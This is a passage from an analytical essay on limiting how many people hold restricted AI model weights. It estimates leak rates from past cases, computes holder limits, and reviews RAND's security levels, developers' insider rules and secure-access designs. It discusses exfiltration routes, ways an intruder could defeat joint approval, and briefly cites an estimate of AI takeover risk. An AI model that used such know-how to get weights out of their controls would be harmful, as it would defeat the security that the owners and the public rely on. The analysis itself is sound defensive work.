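Trade secrets are often ideas, which are harder to contain than weights. In *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) extend RAND's work on weights to the techniques behind AI models. With help from 20 experts, they identified 44 ways an adversary could obtain such a technique. Some techniques fit into a few sentences, and workshop participants thought that even an idea as important as the transformer, the design behind most modern language models, could leak through an overheard phone call. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues conclude that the risk generally rises with the number of employees and contractors who work with a technique. Their main remedy is to divide knowledge so that fewer people know all of it.

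Engineers who change jobs still remember what they learned, even after they return their laptops. California courts do not stop people from joining a competitor merely because they might use what they know. In xAI's suit against OpenAI, the judge found that asking a new employee about past work does not amount to encouraging theft. Some know-how therefore moves between companies with almost every hire, whatever the contracts require.

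People can't memorize model weights, so a company that keeps them on a few monitored machines can employ hundreds of people who understand the model but only a handful who can copy it. A leak rate estimated from trade secrets would probably be too high for weights kept this way, because it would include leaks through conversation and memory. Much of this advantage is lost in a tier that sends the file to 100 universities.

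Leaked weights are also useful to more people than a leaked training technique. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues point out that a thief can run a stolen model immediately, while a stolen technique is valuable only to someone with the computing power, data and engineers to apply it. Thousands of hobbyists could run LLaMA, whereas Ding's documents would have been of little use to them. A technique can still be worth more to a rival company, which can apply it to every later model.

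### What contracts and damages can do

Under the Defend Trade Secrets Act, an owner can recover its losses and the thief's profits, and a court can add up to twice that amount if the theft was wilful and malicious. Such awards can deter people who have something to lose and whom the owner can identify. Suppose a leak does $100 million of damage, the leaker has $200,000, and the owner has an even chance of proving who did it. The expected payment is $100,000, or 0.1% of the damage. A university can pay far more than one of its students, so it has more to fear from liability terms like those OpenAI set for its GPT-2 partners.

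Proving that a trade secret was stolen is often difficult. *The Black Box Problem in AI Trade Secret Litigation* describes a case in which the self-driving car company WeRide accused former executives of taking its code to a new firm. WeRide could not inspect the new firm's code, so its expert argued that nobody could have developed the same driving abilities from scratch in ten weeks. The court accepted this as enough for a preliminary injunction. A fingerprint in a leaked model could give an operator more direct evidence. But even good evidence may be of little use when the thief or the beneficiary is abroad, because lawsuits and prosecutions often fall short in such cases, according to Foley & Lardner's *The First Use of Economic Sanctions to Target Intellectual Property Theft*.

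A court can sometimes contain a theft if it acts before the thief passes the copy on. The order against Li came 39 days after the alleged copying, and it could work because xAI knew who had the files. LLaMA was running on a phone ten days after the torrent appeared, and by then no court could have found every copy. Criminal cases take longer. Ding was sentenced more than four years after his first upload, by which time many models would no longer need protection.

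Damages also compensate the owner, who may not be the main victim. If someone used a leaked pathogen model to cause an outbreak, the developer could sue the leaker for lost licence fees, but that money would not compensate the people who became ill.

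## How many holders a tier can admit

The estimates of p differ by a factor of almost 9,000, from Grimes's lowest rate to the one inferred from LLaMA. The number of people an operator can safely admit varies just as much, depending on which case a new tier most resembles.

| Case | Holders | Vetting | Protection period | Demand for a copy | Penalty | Outcome | Estimated p per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
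| GPT-2 | 4 partners, perhaps 20 people | Negotiated contracts | 9 months, until full release | Moderate | Unlimited liability | No known leak | Below 26% |
| OPT-175B | 668 entities | Staff checked each request | Unclear, as similar models were public | Low, because few could run it | None reported | Apparent copy online within 17 months | 0.07% |
| LLaMA | Unknown, 1,000 assumed | Mainly affiliation | 5 months, until Llama 2 | Very high | None reported | Public after a week | 3.6% |
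| miqu | Unknown, 500 assumed | Selected customers | Unclear | High | None reported | Leaked within about 4 months | 0.42% |
| AlphaFold 3 | Unknown, 1,000 assumed | Online form | Unclear, as similar models are public | Low, because legal access is easy | Copies are traceable | No reported leak in two years | Below 0.15% |
| Mythos Preview (hosted) | None outside the host | Selected organizations | Until partners fixed their software | Very high | Loss of access | Unlisted users from the first day, no known loss of weights | Not applicable |
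| US security clearances | About 4.2 million | Background investigation | Often years | Depends on the secret | Prison | About 55 leak referrals a year | 0.0012% |
| Microsoft's early warnings (MAPP) | About 100 firms | Contract and eligibility rules | Days or weeks | High until customers patch | Expulsion | One confirmed leak, two suspected | 0.09% per firm |
| Trade secrets | Unknown, 10 to 100 million assumed | Employers' checks and contracts | Often years | Mostly from competitors | Damages or prison | About 1,550 US federal suits in 2025 | 0.0016% to 1.6% |

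Among the model weights, leaks tracked demand more closely than vetting. LLaMA and miqu, the two files that many people wanted and could run, leaked fastest. But there are only a handful of cases, and each leak rate for weights is based on one leak or none.

### Limits for three years

With a leak tolerance of 5% and a protection period of three years, the limit is N ≤ 0.0513 / (3p).

| Source of the rate | p per year | Most holders for three years |
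|---|---|---|
| Grimes, lowest (PRISM) | 0.00041% | 4,180 |
| Clearances, all cleared people | 0.0012% | about 1,400 |
| Clearances, if one person in ten sees something worth leaking | 0.012% | about 140 |
| Grimes, highest (FBI laboratory) | 0.0245% | 69 |
| Los Alamos spies | 0.053% | 32 |
| OPT-175B | 0.073% | 23 |
| MAPP, confirmed leak only | 0.086% | 19 organizations |
| Illustrative rate | 0.1% | 17 |
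| MAPP, with both suspected leaks | 0.26% | 6 organizations |
| miqu | 0.42% | 4 |
| LLaMA | 3.6% | 0 |

The rates at the top come from headcounts that include many people who had nothing valuable to leak, while those at the bottom come from programmes that are famous because they leaked. Los Alamos, OPT-175B and MAPP, which fall in between, give limits of 19 to 32 holders. Their agreement is partly luck, because the headcounts are rough and MAPP counts firms rather than people. An operator with no better information could reasonably start from about 20 holders, though the right number might be ten times higher or lower.

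Approving 20 researchers creates far more than 20 holders. If each researcher brings in three students and two administrators, as in the earlier example, each approval adds six holders, so a limit of 17 allows only two researchers.

### Leaks that don't depend on the number of holders

These limits assume that holders leak independently, but several of the cases contradict this. Tai Shen Kuo drew two Pentagon employees, Bergersen and Fondren, into passing information to the same Chinese contact. A single Chinese law applied to all 19 of MAPP's Chinese members. LLaMA's download links worked for anyone who had them, which was a weakness in Meta's system rather than in any one researcher.

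Holders also tend to use the same software. RAND (2024) cites the WannaCry attack, which infected 200,000 computers in 150 countries, and the December 2022 compromise of a component of PyTorch, a widely used tool for building AI models. Someone who exploits a flaw in shared software may be able to reach many holders' machines at once.

The simplest correction is to add a common-cause risk. Let c be the probability, over the whole protection period, of a leak from something all holders share, such as the distribution server. The weights stay contained only if there is no such leak and no holder leaks them, so

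P(at least one leak in T years) = 1 − (1 − c)(1 − p)^(NT)

The risk is c even when N, the number of holders, is zero. An operator who admits fewer people reduces only the risk above c.

If c is 2%, the three-year limit at p = 0.1% falls from 17 holders to 10. At Grimes's lowest rate, it falls from 4,180 to about 2,530. If c is 5%, the operator cannot admit anyone, however trustworthy. A server with a 1.7% chance of a breach each year, or about one in 60, brings c to 5% over three years.

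Nobody has measured c for a weights tier, but the formula shows when cutting N is the wrong priority. With ten very reliable holders (p = 0.01%) and c = 2%, the three-year risk is 2.3%. Removing five holders lowers it only to 2.1%, while halving c lowers it to 1.3%, so the operator should improve the server's security first.

### Careless holders and uncertain rates

When individual leak rates are small, a tier's chance of a leak depends almost entirely on their sum, because the probability that nobody leaks is the product of each holder's probability of not leaking. In a tier of 100 people, 90 might have an annual leak rate of 0.01% and ten careless ones a rate of 0.91%. The mean is 0.1%, and the chance of a leak within a year is 9.5%, the same as if everyone had a rate of 0.1%. An operator who knows the mean can therefore estimate the risk without knowing who the careless people are, although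 removing them would reduce it.

The result is different when the operator is unsure about the rate for the whole tier. Everyone's p may be 0.01%, because the vetting and licence terms work, or 0.91%, because they don't. If the operator gives the first case a 90% probability, the mean is again 0.1%.

| Holders | Chance of a leak in one year if p is known to be 0.1% | Chance if p is 0.01% (90% likely) or 0.91% (10% likely) |
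|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| 100 | 9.5% | 6.9% |
| 1,000 | 63% | 19% |

The expected number of leaks is the same in both columns. With 1,000 holders, though, most of the expected leaks in the second column come from the bad case, where there would be about nine in a year. Concentrating the leaks in one case lowers the chance of having any leak, which matters because the first leak does nearly all the harm.

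This is little help to a cautious operator, because the two columns are nearly the same at low levels of risk. The three-year limit rises only from 17 holders to 21. Uncertainty can also lower the limit if it includes a possibility the operator had ignored. For example, an operator who relied entirely on the OPT-175B rate would admit 23 people for three years, but giving the LLaMA rate a 5% chance of being right cuts that to eight.

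An operator learns little about the true leak rate by starting with a small tier. NTIA's *Policy Approaches*, from the US telecommunications agency, describes a similar approach called staged release, in which a developer widens access as it evaluates the effects. In the example above, a year without a leak among 100 holders would lower the probability of the bad case from 10% to 4.3% and halve the mean rate. But the risk of a leak during that year would be 6.9%, more than the whole tolerance. A year with ten holders would be much safer, but if no leak occurred, the probability of the bad case would fall only to 9.2%. A small tier can still reveal practical faults, such as a reusable download link.

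### Whether p itself changes with N

All of these calculations keep p fixed as the tier grows. No study seems to have tested this assumption, for weights or for any other kind of secret. RAND concludes that techniques known to more people are more likely to leak, but that would be true even if p were constant, and RAND gives no data on individual rates.

Weaker vetting is the most likely reason for p to rise. There is good evidence that checks become lighter as programmes grow. For example, OpenAI negotiated contracts for GPT-2, while Google used an online form for AlphaFold 3. There is less evidence that lighter checks lead to more leaks, because the programmes also differed in demand and in what they protected.

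A leak also becomes harder to trace with more holders, as US leak investigations have shown. Potential leakers plausibly know this and are bolder in a large group, but that is a guess. People may also feel less responsible for a file they share with 5,000 others, but this is pure conjecture, and none of the known leakers gave it as a reason.

Making weights less scarce could lower p, which would be consistent with the lack of reported leaks of AlphaFold 3. But the AlphaFold 3 weights also have public substitutes and carry a traceable mark, so nobody can tell how much the easy access contributes.

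For a larger tier to be safer overall, each holder's annual chance of leaking the weights, p, would have to fall faster than the number of holders, N, rises. If N grew from 100 to 1,000, p would have to fall by more than 90%. If p only halved, from 0.1% to 0.05%, the one-year risk of a leak would still rise from 9.5% to 39%. If p doubled to 0.2%, the risk would reach 86%. Scarcity might fall enough to reduce p that much once almost everyone who wants the weights has them, but by then the tier would hardly be restricted.

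### The risk added by one more person

An operator deciding on a single application needs the marginal risk, meaning the amount by which one more holder raises the chance of a leak. Over one year, this is the risk with N + 1 holders minus the risk with N:

[1 − (1 − p)^(N+1)] − [1 − (1 − p)^N] = (1 − p)^N − (1 − p)^(N+1) = p(1 − p)^N

Adding a holder to a tier that already has N raises the probability of a leak by p(1 − p)^N, which is the probability that the new holder leaks the weights and none of the others does. At p = 0.1%, the new holder adds 0.099 percentage points of risk when there are already ten holders, 0.090 when there are 100, and 0.037 when there are 1,000.

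Suppose every holder brings the same benefit, and a leak does as much harm as 5,000 holders do good in a year. At p = 0.1%, the first person admitted adds five times as much expected harm as benefit. Each further person adds less expected harm but the same benefit, so after about 1,600 admissions the next person is worth admitting. The total net benefit is still negative at that point, and becomes positive only at around 5,000 holders, when the chance of a leak is over 99%.

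The operator should either keep the number of holders as low as possible or publish the weights, because any number in between is worse than one of these two options. Publishing lets everyone benefit from a model that would have leaked anyway. Which option is better depends on whether the total benefit of open release exceeds the harm. In either case, a tier with several thousand holders is hard to justify, except as a way to delay the leak while others prepare for it.

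Holders rarely bring equal benefits, however. An operator will probably admit the most useful projects first, and the hundredth laboratory may repeat what others have already done. In the next table, the second holder adds half as much benefit as the first, the third adds a third as much as the first, and so on. A leak does 50 times as much harm as the first holder does good, and p is again 0.1% for one year.

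| Holders | Total benefit | Expected harm | Net result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 0.05 | 0.95 |
| 20 | 3.6 | 1.0 | 2.6 |
| 100 | 5.2 | 4.8 | 0.4 |
| 1,000 | 7.5 | 31.6 | −24.1 |

The best size here is 20. A twenty-first holder would add slightly more harm than benefit. Open release to a million users would bring a benefit of 14.4 and a harm of 50. If a leak did only 10 units of harm, the best restricted tier would have 111 holders, but open release would be slightly better. A middle size therefore makes sense only when the benefit of each added holder falls quickly and the harm of a leak would far exceed the benefit of open access.

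The harm figure is the weakest part of such a calculation. Operators can estimate it only roughly for a language model, and for a pathogen model it might include a small chance of a pandemic. Using a fixed tolerance such as 5% avoids the need for a harm figure, but choosing that tolerance still implies a judgement about how large the harm would be.

### What is lost by keeping a tier small

The first drawback of a limit of about 20 holders is that it reduces outside scrutiny. Developers have commercial reasons to believe that their models are safe, and outsiders need good access to check this properly. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) distinguishes three levels of access, drawing on 39 experts convened by the Royal United Services Institute, a British security think tank. At the lowest level, an evaluator can only send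 queries and read the answers. The middle level adds partial information about the model's internal workings, and the highest includes the weights.

Evaluators who can only query a model test a limited number of inputs and may misjudge why it gave its answers. Hurel and colleagues think the highest level of access probably gives the most accurate assessment of a model's risks, but they also rate the danger of model theft as high when evaluators can read the model's internals. Giving evaluators the access that best reveals a model's dangers therefore also puts them in a position to leak it.

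Safety research benefits in a similar way. *When is it important that open-weight models aren't released?* (Greenblatt, 2025) considers models that could significantly help amateurs make biological weapons. Greenblatt estimates that publishing such a model's weights might cause around 100,000 deaths a year in expectation, mostly by slightly raising the chance of a pandemic, but calls this estimate quite uncertain. Even so, Greenblatt thinks publication would probably do more good than harm, because outside researchers could retrain the model, study its internals and help prevent a later catastrophe in which people lose control of AI. Greenblatt would not campaign for publication, given the certain harm and doubtful benefit, and expects it to do more harm than good once models can greatly speed up AI research.

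Many people will reject that trade, which depends on Greenblatt's estimate of a roughly 30% chance of an AI takeover. But Greenblatt adds that open release would offer much less if companies gave safety researchers better access to their models. A restricted tier could therefore provide much of the research benefit without publishing the weights, as long as it admitted the researchers who would do that work.

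Fairness is the hardest of these benefits to reconcile with a small N. An operator with 20 places will be tempted to fill them with well-known scientists at rich universities, who are easy to check and likely to produce results. Meta gave priority to applicants with earlier publications when it shared OPT-175B. A capable researcher at a little-known institution may be no more likely to leak the weights, and could qualify under the NTI framework.

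### RAND's limits and developers' rules on insiders

RAND advises AI companies to keep all copies of the weights on a few monitored systems and to authorize fewer people to access them. RAND's security level that limits copying to 20 people also bars staff from making extra copies for convenience and requires everyone with access to undergo extensive screening every six months.

RAND based its limit of 20 people on its experts' judgement, not on a leak rate. At p = 0.1%, 20 people able to copy the weights would have a 5.8% chance of causing a leak in three years, so the limit happens to be close to the 17 calculated above. The similarity doesn't prove that either figure is right, especially as RAND's 20 would work under much closer supervision than a university researcher.

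RAND's next security level, meant to withstand most operations by leading state hackers, allows third parties no access to the weights. A tier that sends the weights to even one outside laboratory therefore cannot meet that standard. An operator worried about state hackers would have to keep the weights in-house or accept weaker protection.

Developers' policies cover who must approve access in more detail than how many people may have it. In October 2023, OpenAI said that it did not distribute its unreleased weights beyond itself and Microsoft, according to VentureBeat's *Why Anthropic and OpenAI are obsessed with securing LLM model weights*. In a 2025 statement on security, OpenAI listed insiders among the threats it invests in countering. It promised to continuously oversee everyone with access to its models and said that nobody would get access without its direct approval. This rule is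 sensible, but it doesn't limit the number of holders.

Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) introduced stricter security against theft of the weights, starting with Claude Opus 4. The company's policy at that time distinguished basic insiders, who were employees without access to the systems that process the weights, from sophisticated insiders, who had such access or could request it. The new standard did not promise to stop sophisticated insiders, so in effect Anthropic promised to protect the weights from most of its staff but not from the people most likely to be holders. One critic objected that sophisticated insiders might also include people at the cloud companies that run Anthropic's models, which could mean hundreds more.

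Anthropic was at least candid in making that exclusion, since stopping someone who needs the weights for work is much harder than stopping a colleague who doesn't. The exclusion may no longer apply, because Anthropic has since rewritten the policy. The version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect in July provides for risk reports and external review.

### Admitting more people at the same risk

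The most effective way to serve more researchers is to let them use the weights without being able to copy them. If 300 researchers each hold a copy for three years at p = 0.1% per year, the chance of a leak is 59%. Three secure computing centres with five administrators each could serve the same 300 people with only 15 holders, which lowers the chance to 4.4%. This assumes that users can never copy the weights out. If each user had a 0.002% chance per year of doing so, one-fiftieth of a holder's rate, the total chance of a leak would be 6.1%.

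RAND describes several ways to set up such access. Users might work only through functions that the security team has approved, such as one that returns the model's answers. They might run any program on a machine that limits how much data can leave, for example to less than 1% of the size of the weights per year. Or they might work freely on an isolated network in a room where nobody can bring in or take out a storage device. The last option suits research on a model's internals best, because many existing tools for that work need to read the full weights, but it is expensive and hard to expand.

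The limit on outgoing data has to apply to all users together. RAND suggests that each approved researcher might get 1 gigabyte a month, with perhaps 50 accounts. Fifty people together could take out 600 gigabytes in a year, more than half of a one-terabyte model. The method hardly works for small scientific models. AlphaFold 3's weights take up about 1 gigabyte, so one researcher's monthly allowance would cover the whole file, while a limit of 1% a year would leave all users only 10 megabytes to share. RAND acknowledges that limiting output may stop being practical if much smaller models become dangerous. The operator of a protein model would do better to offer approved functions or an isolated room.

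Sharing machines also moves some of the risk from p to c. A thief would have to break into one of three centres instead of one of 300 laboratories, and each centre is a more obvious target. The arrangement is still safer if the centres can afford guards, monitoring and specialist staff that a biology department cannot.

Shortening each person's access is an easier measure. An operator could replace 17 people who each have access for three years with 102 people over the same period, 17 at a time for six months each. The operator can end access on a shared machine by closing the account, but has to rely on researchers to delete every copy from their own computers. Hurel and colleagues recommend login credentials that expire automatically, because forgotten accounts give attackers a way in.

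Rotating access could raise the risk of a leak if people are most likely to leak a file when they first receive it. In the version of the LLaMA estimate where all the risk comes at admission, each admission carries about a 0.07% chance of a leak. Admitting 17 people would then carry a 1.2% risk, while admitting 102 would carry a 6.8% risk, however briefly each had the file. Since nobody knows which version is right, rotation is safer on shared machines, where a new user never receives a copy.

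Requiring joint approval reduces the risk from the holders who remain. RAND recommends that several people, including a senior executive, approve each new copy of the full weights. If 100 people could each copy the file alone, and each had an independent 0.1% chance of being willing to leak it in a given year, the chance of at least one willing person would be 9.5%. If copying took two people, the chance of at least two willing people in the same year would be about 0.5%, and they would also have to find each other.

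The calculation underestimates the risk of theft, because an attacker who has taken over one employee's computer may also take over a second. To counter this, RAND suggests delaying any change to the software that controls access to the weights by at least 24 hours, so that an intruder cannot propose and approve one overnight. Joint approval also does not prevent accidents such as a misconfigured backup. It works only on a machine that blocks copying until the other approvers agree, so it does not protect weights that a researcher already has on a laptop.
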